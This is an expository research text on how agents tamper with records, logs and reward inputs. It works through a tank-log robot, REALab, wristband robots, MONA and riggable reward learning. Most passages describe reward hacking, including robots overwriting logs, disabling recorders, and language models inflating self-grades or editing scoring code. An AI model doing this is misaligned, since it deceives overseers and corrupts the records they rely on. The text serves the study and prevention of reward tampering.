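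Interference that happens before data enters the log is hard to find by inspecting the log, because the sensor worked and the log stored its reading accurately. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages an economy and earns its reward from economic indicators. It might influence survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. The survey database could still record every respondent's answer accurately.

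Photographic film, an example from *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (2024), illustrates the difference between a false entry and a later alteration. A viewer can work out a past scene from a photograph because the film started in a known blank state, light from the scene changed it, and it has stayed stable since. A false entry interferes with the exposure, while a later alteration breaks the assumption of stability. The final photograph may look the same either way, but with a later alteration, a correct record existed for a while, and someone may have read or copied it. Tamper-evident logs make use of this interval.

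The registers in REALab illustrate interference at the point of reading. A register stores a number as the distance between a base block and an offset block. To write a number, the system places the offset block at that distance from the base block's original position. To read it, the system measures the distance from the base block's current position. Suppose the stored value is 5. If the agent pushes the offset block 3 units further away, the register reads 8, but the next write corrects the offset block's position. If the agent instead pushes the base block 3 units the other way, the register again reads 8 even though the offset block is still where the system put it, and every later value will also read 3 too high. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which reports experiments on the platform, likewise says that moving the offset block corrupts the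 next piece of feedback, while moving the base block corrupts all the feedback after that.

A reader's rule ρ therefore depends on things that also exist in the present, such as a scale, a code book or the manager's own beliefs. A modeller can include these in L_T or represent them separately in the state. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes a similar division for agents that interfere with their rewards. An agent may manipulate the inputs to the reward function, rewrite the function's code, or influence the people whose feedback trains it. Manipulating inputs includes altering the entry or anything earlier in the process that produces it, while the other two change the reward that a given input produces. An agent's incentive to do any of these depends on how its reward is computed.

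### The trusting reader and the informed reader

The unaltered log contains "no spill" with probability 0.66. If the robot overwrites every "spill" entry with "no spill", that probability rises to 1. The probability of a spill is 0.3 in both cases.

A manager who trusts the log reads "no spill" and puts the probability of a spill at about 0.045. A manager who knows that the robot writes "no spill" whether or not a spill happened stays at the prior probability of 0.3, because the entry gives no information about the tank.

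Both managers use Bayes' rule but condition on different events. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2011) distinguishes the event that something occurred from the event that someone observed it, and warns that ignoring the difference can lead to wrong probabilities. The trusting manager conditions on the sensor having read "no spill", while the informed manager conditions on the log containing "no spill" at time 4, which can happen after either reading.

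The same mistake is possible when nobody lies. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. One prisoner, whose chance of dying is 2/3, asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer truthfully names one. The prisoner now sees only two possible survivors and lowers his own chance of dying to 1/2, but he would have done so whichever name he heard. If the jailer picks a name at random when both of the others will die, the correct figure is still 2/3. The paper traces the error to a model that includes the possible facts but not the protocol, the rule by which the jailer decides what to say.

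The prisoner's reasoning breaks the rule that beliefs must average out to their starting value, because if every possible answer lowers the probability of death, the average falls too. The trusting manager has the same problem. The log contains "no spill" every morning, so this manager's belief is always 0.045, even though the tank spills on 30% of nights. The informed manager's belief is always 0.3, which matches the spill rate.

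For a digital log, knowing the protocol partly means knowing what software can write to it. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* makes this point about computer memory in general, where the contents of one piece of memory are informative about what the rest of the computer was doing earlier only if the reader also knows which program is running. The trusting manager assumes a program that only copies sensor readings, but another program is overwriting some of them.

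A manager who knows that the robot overwrites every "spill" entry is not deceived, but cannot recover the lost readings, so the log is no more useful than having none. If a manager calls a cleaning crew whenever the probability of a spill is above 0.5, an unaltered log would lead to a call on 34% of mornings. With every "spill" entry overwritten, neither the informed manager nor one who trusts the log ever calls. If the threshold is 0.25 instead, the trusting manager still never calls, while the informed manager calls every morning, and 70% of the visits are unnecessary.

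### Partial alteration

Now suppose that the robot overwrites a "spill" entry only with probability q. There are two ways for the log to contain "no spill" after a real spill. The sensor may have missed it, with probability 0.03, or the sensor may have caught it and the robot then overwrote the entry, with probability 0.27q. In total, the log contains "no spill" with probability 0.66 + 0.34q. The correct belief after reading "no spill" is therefore

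P(spill | L₄ = "no spill") = (0.03 + 0.27q) / (0.66 + 0.34q)

| q | Probability that the log contains "no spill" | Correct probability of a spill after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

A real manager may not know q. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) studies a related problem, in which some process has hidden part of the data. It credits Shafer with arguing that people must know that process to update correctly, and with observing that they often don't. The paper derives a "conservative updating rule" that avoids unwarranted assumptions about the process. A similarly cautious manager could give a range instead of a single figure. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of a spill after a "no spill" entry is between 0.045 and 0.3.

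Even this range assumes that the robot treats all "spill" entries alike. Suppose it first checks the floor and overwrites only the entries that are true. The log then contains "no spill" with probability 0.93. The probability that it contains "no spill" and the tank has spilled is 0.30, so the correct belief after a "no spill" entry is 0.30/0.93, or about 0.32. Such an entry now makes a spill slightly more likely than it was before reading the log. The remaining "spill" entries are all false alarms, so anyone who knows this policy can read them as proof that the tank has not spilled. If the robot instead overwrites only the false alarms, every remaining "spill" entry is true, and the probability of a spill after "no spill" falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. The two robots have the same access to the log and use the same action, but the first nearly reverses what the entries indicate, while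 the second makes the log more accurate.

### Why honest entries lose value

At q = 0.1, about 95% of the "no spill" entries are exactly as the sensor wrote them, but the probability of a spill given such an entry is nearly double what it would be with an unaltered log. Entries the robot altered look the same as the rest, so the manager has to apply the higher probability to every "no spill" entry.

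Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, describes an account of this effect that the philosopher Don Fallis developed for deepfakes, which are realistic videos of things that never happened. How much a signal tells an observer depends on how likely it is when the thing it indicates is true, compared with when it is false. A coral snake's colouring indicates venom, but it does so less well in places where harmless king snakes have similar colouring. The coral snakes have not changed. For the log, the comparison is between a quiet night and a spill:

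P("no spill" entry | quiet night) / P("no spill" entry | spill) = (0.9 + 0.1q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

This ratio is 9 for an unaltered log, 4.8 at q = 0.1, and 1.7 at q = 0.5. At q = 1 the ratio is 1, so the entry provides no evidence.

Harris settles on the view that the damage depends on how likely fakes are to exist in that setting, and rejects two alternatives. The first is that only fakes that exist do the damage. But suppose a politician's opponents were about to release a fake video and cancelled the plan only because a genuine one turned up. Viewers of the genuine video could easily have been fooled, even though no fake exists. The second is that the mere ability to make fakes is enough. Harris thinks this is too sceptical, because people have always been able to lie, yet others still learn from what they say.

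The tank example supports this answer. Suppose the robot has never altered the log, but the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot overwrites every "spill" entry. For a single reading, this has the same effect as q = 0.2, and the manager's probability of a spill after "no spill" is about 0.12 instead of 0.045. The robot's honesty does not help unless the manager can confirm it. But write access alone does no harm if the manager has good reason to think the robot will not use it.

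The loss can also be small. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) argues in reply to Fallis that deepfakes may make false positives more likely and still pose a negligible threat to knowledge. At q = 0.01, the probability of a spill after "no spill" is 0.049, and few managers would act differently because of the extra 0.004.

In *A Non-Idealised Account of Records*, Mason takes a stricter view. She argues that a single-particle memory subject to errors cannot serve as a record even when its state happens to be correct, because nobody can tell the correct cases from the others. The formula suggests a gradual loss instead, though Mason's own standard, a strong likelihood of being correct, also allows for degrees. Her remedy is redundancy, which means storing the information in several places so that errors are unlikely to affect every copy. This works well against independent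 faults. If each of three copies has a 10% chance of corruption, all three will be corrupted together one time in a thousand. But if a robot can reach all three and decides to overwrite them on 10% of mornings, they will all be lost together a hundred times as often.

An agent that can no longer rely on a record has to keep more information elsewhere. Martin and colleagues define an artifact as a present observation that guarantees an earlier one. For example, a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once saw the page unfolded. They prove that an agent whose history contains an artifact can drop at least one observation from that history and still predict the next observation equally well. They also show that adding noise to the environment can remove the guarantee. If a flatmate sometimes folds pages at random, the reader can't rely on the fold and needs to remember the page number.

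Doubt about records can also benefit people who want to dismiss true ones. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* uses the term "liar's dividend" for cases in which someone with an interest in discrediting a genuine video dismisses it as a deepfake. This excuse is not available if the robot is known to overwrite only "spill" entries and to treat them all alike, because the probability of a spill given a surviving "spill" entry is still about 0.79 for any q below 1. But a manager who knows only that the log is editable does not know which way someone might have changed it, so an operator who left the valve open can claim that the "spill" entry is a forgery.

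## Rewards computed from records

Suppose the manager now not only draws conclusions from the log but also pays the robot a bonus of 1 for each night without a spill. Under a state-based reward, the robot earns 1 if the tank stayed sound, regardless of what anyone writes later. Under a record-based reward, it earns 1 if the log contains "no spill" when the manager works out the bonus. The two rules would pay the same if the log were accurate and nobody could edit it. They differ in how long the robot can influence what it earns for a given night.

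### When a reward is settled

Under a state-based reward, the total that the robot can expect at time t splits into two parts. Here π is the policy it follows from time t onwards:

E[total | hₜ, π] = E[Σ R(sᵢ, aᵢ) for i < t | hₜ] + E[Σ R(sᵢ, aᵢ) for i ≥ t | hₜ, π]

The first part doesn't contain π, because later actions cannot change earlier states. The robot may not know how large this part is, since it may never have learned whether the tank spilled, but the amount is the same whatever it does next. The best policy is therefore the one that maximises the second part, and past rewards do not affect planning.

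Most descriptions of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, leave past rewards out of the agent's goal without comment. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write the goal as the current reward plus the expected sum of future ones. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give pseudocode for a standard agent that likewise adds up only the rewards still to come.

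Under a record-based reward, the manager scores every night at a single time T, using the log as it then stands:

total = Σₖ g(ρₖ(L_T))

Here ρₖ(L_T) is what the manager concludes about night k, and g is the payment for that conclusion. Every term depends on L_T, so any action before T that can change the log can affect the payment for any earlier night. This still fits the POMDP, because the reward can be zero until time T and then depend on the state at T, which includes the log. Past rewards still don't affect planning, but all rewards before T are zero.

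The difference grows with the delay before the bonus is calculated. Suppose the manager calculates it once a month, after 30 nights, and the robot gains access to the log on the last morning. Under a state-based reward, the robot has nothing to gain because it can no longer change what happened on those nights. Under a record-based reward, an unaltered log gives an average reward of 30 × 0.66 = 19.8, and overwriting every "spill" entry raises this to 30. If getting access takes a fixed effort, such as finding a password, that effort may be worthwhile for ten nights' bonuses even if it isn't for one. If the manager instead scored each entry as soon as the sensor wrote it, the robot would have no time to alter it first, though it could still gain by covering the sensor beforehand.

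### The tank with a bonus

To compare alteration with honest work, we also give the robot an evening shift before time 1, when it can tighten the valve. Tightening the valve reliably prevents a spill that night. The table shows the average reward per night, ignoring for now any penalty for the actions themselves.

| What the robot does | State-based reward | Record-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.66 |
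| Tightens the valve in the evening | 1 | 0.9 |
| Overwrites any "spill" entry in the morning | 0.7 | 1 |

The record-based figure for doing nothing is the probability that an unaltered log contains "no spill". Tightening the valve earns only 0.9 because the sensor still gives a false alarm on one in ten nights without a spill. Overwriting the log removes both true and false alarms, so it earns more than even perfect spill prevention would with an unaltered log.

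Now suppose tightening the valve reduces the robot's reward by v and each overwrite reduces it by w. Under the state-based reward, the robot tightens the valve if v is below 0.3 and never gains by overwriting. Under the record-based reward, if the robot can't reach the log, it tightens the valve if v is below 0.24. If it can reach the log and there is a "spill" entry in the morning, it earns 0 by leaving the entry alone and 1 − w by overwriting it, so overwriting earns more whenever w is below 1.

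Access to the log also reduces the value of prevention. A robot that only overwrites will do so on 34% of mornings and earn 1 − 0.34w on average. If it also tightens the valve, it has only false alarms to overwrite, so it earns 1 − 0.1w − v. Tightening the valve is therefore worthwhile only if v is below 0.24w. If v and w are both 0.1, a robot without access to the log would tighten the valve, since this earns 0.8 instead of 0.66. A robot with access would earn 0.966 by overwriting alone and 0.89 by doing both, so it leaves the valve loose and the tank spills on 30% of nights. A penalty for detected alteration would work by raising w.

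The state-based reward gives the robot no reason to protect the log, either. If overwriting the log has no downside for the robot, the robot is indifferent to it, and any small side benefit could lead it to do so. In practice, the manager also can't base a bonus on the tank itself, because the manager sees only the log.

An agent that learns from experience what earns a reward may be unable to tell the two rules apart. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that when a reward is meant to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was what mattered, and no observation can refute this. In the tank example, the evidence even favours the wrong conclusion. After a false alarm, the tank is sound but the robot gets nothing, so "the log earns the bonus" predicts the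 payments better than "the tank earns the bonus".

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a case where the record is a wristband. Their concert robot meets each attendee at the door and can give them a wristband that says "18 and over", refuse them one, or ask for ID and then label them correctly. As before, half the attendees are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. If the robot gives or refuses a wristband without asking for ID, there is a 1% chance that human staff then check the person's ID. If the robot was wrong, the staff correct the wristband and the robot loses 1 unit of reward. It also loses 1 whenever it asks for ID, because the venue doesn't want to hassle people.

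Later in the evening the same robot works at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one.

Each set of rewards works well alone. If only the rewards at the door count, the robot labels people by how they look. This has an expected penalty of 1/300, since one label in three is wrong and staff check one person in a hundred, whereas going against appearances would double the penalty. If only the rewards at the bar count, the robot serves exactly the people with wristbands. When the two are added together, it has these options:

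- **Honest labelling.** Half the attendees end up with a wristband and buy a drink, so the robot earns 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50 per attendee.
- **Labelling everyone an adult.** Staff catch the robot only when the person is a minor and they happen to check, which has probability 1/200. It then loses 1 and sells no drink. Otherwise it earns 1. The average is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

Asking everyone for ID would earn −1/2, so the robot gives everyone a wristband and then serves everyone who still has one. Once it is at the bar, its rewards from the door are in the past and it considers only the drinks. The problem is the decision at the door, when the reward for drinks has not yet been determined and depends on a record the robot is about to write.

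More checking would help, but staff would have to check more than three quarters of attendees for honest labelling to be the better policy. If they check a fraction q, honest labelling earns 1/2 − q/3 and labelling everyone an adult earns 1 − q.

The wristband records an age group that was fixed before the attendee arrived, and the robot cannot make anyone older. When the robot gives a minor the wrong wristband, it makes a false entry, not a retroactive alteration, because it never replaces a correct label with a wrong one. Staff later correct wrong labels. The robot still has apparent backward influence, because it labels people after their age group is fixed.

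### Paying for the initial state

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer several remedies, and the one that bears most directly on records is the policy counterfactual. Instead of asking whether the customer has a wristband, the reward depends on whether the customer would have had one if the robot had followed some default policy, such as always asking for ID. After a history h, the probability of this is

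P(Y | h) = Σₛ P(s₀ = s | h) · P(wristband | s₀ = s, default policy)

With an ID check, every adult gets a wristband and no minor does, so the second factor is 1 for adults and 0 for minors. The formula then reduces to P(adult | h), the probability of the initial state. The reward for a drink is now 2 · P(adult | h) − 1, which is 1/3 for someone who looks mature and −1/3 for someone who looks young.

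Giving a wristband to a minor no longer makes the minor's drink more valuable. The robot's choice of label is not evidence about age, and the lack of a correction is only weak evidence because staff check only occasionally. After the robot labels a mature-looking person an adult and staff make no correction, the probability that the person is an adult rises only from 2/3 to 200/299, or about 0.669. The robot can still learn about the initial state, but its actions cannot change its expected belief. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that a robot with this reward gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The robot never has to follow the default policy, which would be a poor policy because it requires asking for ID every time.

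The method requires the designer to choose a suitable default policy. The robot must know how the world works, including the share of adults, how often people's looks are misleading and how often staff check, and must apply Bayes' rule to its full history. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the robot knows the true model. If its model is wrong, they say the calculation should use the same wrong model. This prevents the robot from expecting to gain by manipulating labels, but it doesn't make the labels correct. If only 40% of mature-looking people were adults, a robot that believed the figure was 67% would keep serving them.

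The policy counterfactual is also better suited to the age example than to the tank example. Nobody wants the robot to influence people's ages, but the manager does want it to prevent spills. If the initial state were the tank's condition before the evening shift, the reward would depend on what would have happened under the default policy, so the robot would earn nothing extra for tightening the valve. The manager should instead treat the spill as fixed only from time 1 and set the reward to P(no spill | h). For a robot that does nothing in the evening, this averages 0.7. Overwriting the log in the morning doesn't change the average, because the history h still contains the original reading and the overwriting. Tightening the valve raises the reward to 1. These averages match the state-based column of the table, and the manager can calculate them without seeing the tank, but only with access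 to the robot's true history.

### Tampering with the input to a reward function

Everitt and colleagues study this type of problem more generally. They distinguish function tampering, such as rewriting the manager's bonus formula, from input tampering, such as overwriting the log.

Tampering with the reward function and tampering with the records it reads call for different remedies. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter illustrate function tampering with a grid on which words spell out the rule for earning rewards. The agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but because there are more rocks than diamonds, it can earn most by pushing the words around until the rule rewards rocks. Their remedy is an agent that judges every plan by the rule in force now. A plan to change the rule and collect rocks then scores badly, because the current rule rewards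 diamonds. This remedy doesn't help when a robot falsifies its log, because an unchanged bonus formula pays 1 for "no spill" whether the sensor or the robot wrote the entry.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with another grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent should push a diamond into a goal area, but it sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special square adds a fake diamond to the view. The fake stays in place as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by adding fakes to all four visible squares and then walking to the goal without putting a real diamond there. The fakes distort later readings but don't alter stored ones, so adding them is more like covering the tank's sensor than editing its log.

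Tampering hinders the agent in this example because the agent and its reward function share a lens. Four fake diamonds leave the agent unable to see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive to tamper, and that the disincentive disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate observations. This is the case for the tank robot, which has its own copy of the reading and so loses no information by overwriting the manager's.

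One solution they consider is a history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has observed and done. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering. The full history shows whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can be designed to give reward only while it has. In the grid, the function would give reward only if the agent takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. Visiting the square that adds fake diamonds would break the sequence and end the reward.

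Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who already knew such a policy could simply program it. A useful function would reward success achieved in many ways, which is harder when the agent can influence what its observations mean. A history-based function also cannot stop function tampering, because the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it.

Their other solution, which they take from the researcher Bill Hibbard, is a belief-based reward. The agent maintains a belief about the hidden state for planning, and the reward function takes this belief as input instead of the latest observation. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its own lens should still believe that the goal area is empty. However, the reward function has to interpret the belief correctly. If (0.9, 0.1) means 90% confidence in success and a later version of the agent's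 model lists the two possibilities in the opposite order, the same numbers will produce the opposite reward. A belief also can't contain more information than the history it summarises.

### If the agent can alter the stored history

The result about history-based rewards assumes that the reward is computed from the true history hₜ, but an actual reward function has to read a stored copy, which can be altered like any other record.

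Tightening the valve every evening is a deterministic policy that reliably prevents the tank from spilling. A history-based reward can therefore be 1 if the history shows that the robot tightened the valve and 0 otherwise. This reward needs neither the sensor nor the log, and it works perfectly with the true history. But if the reward function reads a file that the robot can edit, the robot can leave the valve alone, write "tightened valve" in the file and collect 1. If writing the line takes less effort than tightening the valve, the robot does better by writing it, and the tank still spills on 30% of nights.

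Let m be a stored history that a diligent robot would have produced. If a lazy robot can also leave the file in the condition m, any reward function computed from the file must give both robots the same reward. Using P(no spill | m) as the reward fails for the same reason, because the lazy robot's reward would be calculated from a false report that it had tightened the valve. The theorem still holds for the true history, but the designer now has to secure the stored history instead of the observations.

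The reward may remain intact if the robot has only partial access to the records. Suppose a separate recorder adds a line to the file after every action, including edits to the file. The robot can delete the line recording an edit, but the deletion is also an edit and produces a new line. As long as the recorder keeps running, the file never quite matches the diligent robot's. The robot can get around this by disabling the recorder, or by leaving behind a program that makes the change later without further action from the robot.

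### REALab

In 2020, DeepMind used its REALab platform to test such incentives with trained agents. The platform keeps the two columns of the tank table separate. The environment's designer defines a true reward from the underlying simulation state. This reward serves only to evaluate the agent, which never receives it. The agent's designer chooses what feedback the agent learns from, and that feedback passes through the movable blocks. Kumar and colleagues formalise this as a corrupt feedback MDP, in which a "corruption function" turns the feedback the system sends into the feedback the agent observes, depending on the state of the world when it arrives. The system writes a value, and the agent reads it one time step later. If the agent pushes a block during that step, it alters a value the system has already stored, so retroactive alteration is possible even with so short a delay.

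*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* gives results for the main task, in which the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can then stand on a sensor to open a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the written and observed values ever differ by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
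|---|---|---|
| Learns from the true reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard learner, reads its reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Decoupled approval, policy-gradient version | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning version | 12% | 11.9 |

The standard learner ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried off. This raised its observed returns to about 300 times their usual size. The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% shows how often they get knocked out of place by accident.

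In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It performs one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If the action it performs moves a block and adds 50 to the feedback, the extra 50 goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average moving blocks gains no advantage over other actions. This assumes the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, so it wouldn't cover a robot that could raise the ratings of particular actions. The method also needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term value of an action, and the experiments used a network trained on the true reward as the supervisor.

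### Experiments since 2025

REALab's agents had to discover by trial and error that moving blocks increased their reward. Later work has tested other remedies and studied the question in language models, which can often recognise a scoring mechanism.

Farquhar and colleagues address cases where an agent alters something now to gain reward later. In their Camera Dropbox grid, the agent is meant to score with one block, but it can score twice if it first obstructs the camera that its reward depends on. Obstructing the camera earns no reward until later steps. Their method, MONA, therefore trains the agent to consider only the immediate reward for each action, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. They prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent's incentive is limited to the current step. A manager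 using this method would approve of tightening the valve because it should prevent spills, without waiting to see the log. If approval depends on observed outcomes, the agent can again have an incentive to set up later rewards. The method also doesn't prevent tricks that are rewarded within a single step, and it keeps agents from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast from the published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Ordinary training led to camera blocking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval never did and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned estimate. In short training runs, the best version never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Because it had mostly failed to learn the task, these runs provide little evidence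 about whether a more capable agent would find ways to exploit a learned overseer.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a simple proof that, under certain conditions, an agent always gets more observed reward by controlling the measurement than by acting honestly. Suppose that one action is always available and produces the maximum observed reward of 1, while no honest action has an expected reward above r, which is below 1. The manipulating action is then better than any honest action by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future, because taking it gives up no future opportunities. For the tank, the best honest record-based reward is 0.9, so the advantage is the 0.1 in the table. The proof leaves out any extra penalty for manipulation, which would have to be below 1 − r for the argument to hold.

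They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on tasks where the model graded its own answers. When Llama's grade set its reward for writing summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries was about 0.05. When an external score set the reward, quality was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded the true quality by 0.92 when they set its reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't affect it. Part of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the reward added the rest. The inflated grades were records that were already false when the model wrote them.

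Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave larger models a set of older test grids in text form. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, and its observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 but a true score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap shows that observed reward can mislead an evaluator, but it isn't good evidence that the model set out to fake its results, because the prompts didn't explain the task or the rewards. In other grids from the set, training smaller models on the observed reward widened the gap between observed reward and true score.

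The closest modern counterpart to REALab's comparison of written and observed values is *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026). Language-model agents had to improve a machine-learning program in a workspace where they could also edit the code that scored it. The researchers compared the reported score with one from a protected copy of the scoring code. Agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the episodes, without any instruction to cheat. The models were small, and this count includes any edit to the scoring file, whatever its purpose. Where the edits took effect, however, the reported scores were often well above those from the protected copy. Scoring from the protected copy removed this inflation and made typical runs 25% to 31% longer.

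Protecting the scoring code deals with function tampering, but the inputs need protection too. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early action can change something the scoring procedure reads later, so even a correct function can give a misleading result.

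## Learning a goal from evidence about the past

So far the tank robot has known what earns its reward. Some agents have to learn this from someone's instructions or preferences, and much of the evidence is in records. Suppose the owner leaves a standing order to scrub the yard if the tank spilled last night and to inspect the pipes otherwise. The robot has time for only one job. Scrubbing earns 0.4 when scrubbing is the goal, inspecting earns 1 when inspecting is the goal, and the wrong job earns nothing.

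The robot could infer its goal from everything it has observed, using P(spill | h). Its best plan is then to scrub after a "spill" reading and inspect after a "no spill" reading, which earns 0.27 × 0.4 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.738 on average. Overwriting the log makes no difference, because the robot still knows the original reading.

The designer could instead define the goal by what the log contains at the end of the day. A robot that leaves the log alone and does the matching job then earns 0.34 × 0.4 + 0.66 × 1 = 0.796, while one that overwrites every "spill" entry and inspects the pipes earns 1. The robot could even inspect the pipes in the morning and overwrite the entry in the afternoon, which would retroactively make inspecting the correct job.

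*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described the general problem that an agent still learning its values also acts on its current ones, and this conflict gives it a motive to manipulate what it learns.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues give exact definitions. In their model, a reward function R assigns one total to a complete history hₙ of n steps. A learning process ρ gives each candidate reward function a probability, P(R | hₙ, ρ), that depends on the complete history. The value of a policy π is

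V(π) = Σₕ P(hₙ | π) · Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R(hₙ)

The reward function the agent ends up with scores the whole history, including the steps the agent took before learning that function. The robot can therefore gain by doing the easy job first and justifying it afterwards.

The agent doesn't know which environment μ it is in, and it starts with a prior ξ over the possible ones. After any complete history, the candidate reward functions have an average, weighted by their probabilities. The definitions are then:

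- **Unriggable:** from every point in the history, the expected value of this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there.
- **Riggable:** the expected value depends on the policy.
- **Uninfluenceable:** some rule η gives the probability of each reward function from the environment alone, and the agent only learns which environment it is in.

In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

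P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's expected goal depends only on its expected belief about the environment, which its choices don't change. Honest evidence leaves the probability of a spill at 0.3 on average for the same reason. A process that defines the robot's goal by the spill itself is uninfluenceable. One that defines it by the final log is riggable, because the average weight on scrubbing is 0.34 if the robot leaves the log alone and 0 if it overwrites every "spill" entry.

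Whether the process is riggable depends on when the robot starts. A robot on duty the evening before could tighten the valve to ensure that its job will be to inspect the pipes. The process is then riggable even if the goal depends on the tank, though the owner would probably be pleased with the result.

An uninfluenceable process can also lead to a bad goal. The reverse instruction, to scrub after a quiet night and inspect after a spill, is just as uninfluenceable. If the owner's fixed instruction is "make sure the log contains no spills", the robot can't influence its goal but has a good reason to overwrite the log.

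### The career example

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The first answer is final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The learning process stays the same, but its classification depends on what the child believes about the parents.

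| Child's prior | Probability of "banker" from the mother | Probability of "banker" from the father | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

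If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

In the middle row, no rule η can fix the right career in each environment. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and becomes certain that banking is right, so η would have to make banking right in that environment. A child who asks the father hears "doctor" and becomes certain that medicine is right, so η would have to make medicine right there too, but it can assign only one career to each environment. The child's choice of parent therefore partly determines the goal, although it doesn't shift the average.

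Asking the mother and asking the father give the same chance of "banker" only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. If the child finds a diary showing that the mother favours banking, asking her is certain to lead to banking, while asking the father still leads to it only half the time, so the process becomes riggable. If the child knows that the parents agree, the child can infer from the same diary what both will say, so the choice of parent still makes no difference.

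Riggable processes can also make an agent waste reward. Suppose that the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. But asking the father and then choosing the same career would have earned 1 more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads an optimal agent to do it.

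### Reversing a goal without changing the average

In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for the two sides without swapping the sides themselves. The reward function that favours white has probability 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and it can lose on purpose much more easily than it can win.

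The example relies on a fair coin. If the tank robot changed every "spill" entry to "no spill" and vice versa, the chance of a "spill" entry would rise from 34% to 66%, and the average goal would shift. But the robot could instead replace each entry with a random one that is "spill" 34% of the time. The average goal would then stay the same, even though the entries would be unrelated to the tank.

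Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. A policy's value depends only on the average reward function, so both processes have the same optimal policies.

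The equality holds only for averages, and the matching process can look strange. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, one solution uses these reward functions, where B stands for the banker function and D for the doctor function:

| Environment | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both parents would say "banker" | 3/2 B − 1/2 D |
| Both parents would say "doctor" | 3/2 D − 1/2 B |
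| The parents would disagree | 1/2 B + 1/2 D |

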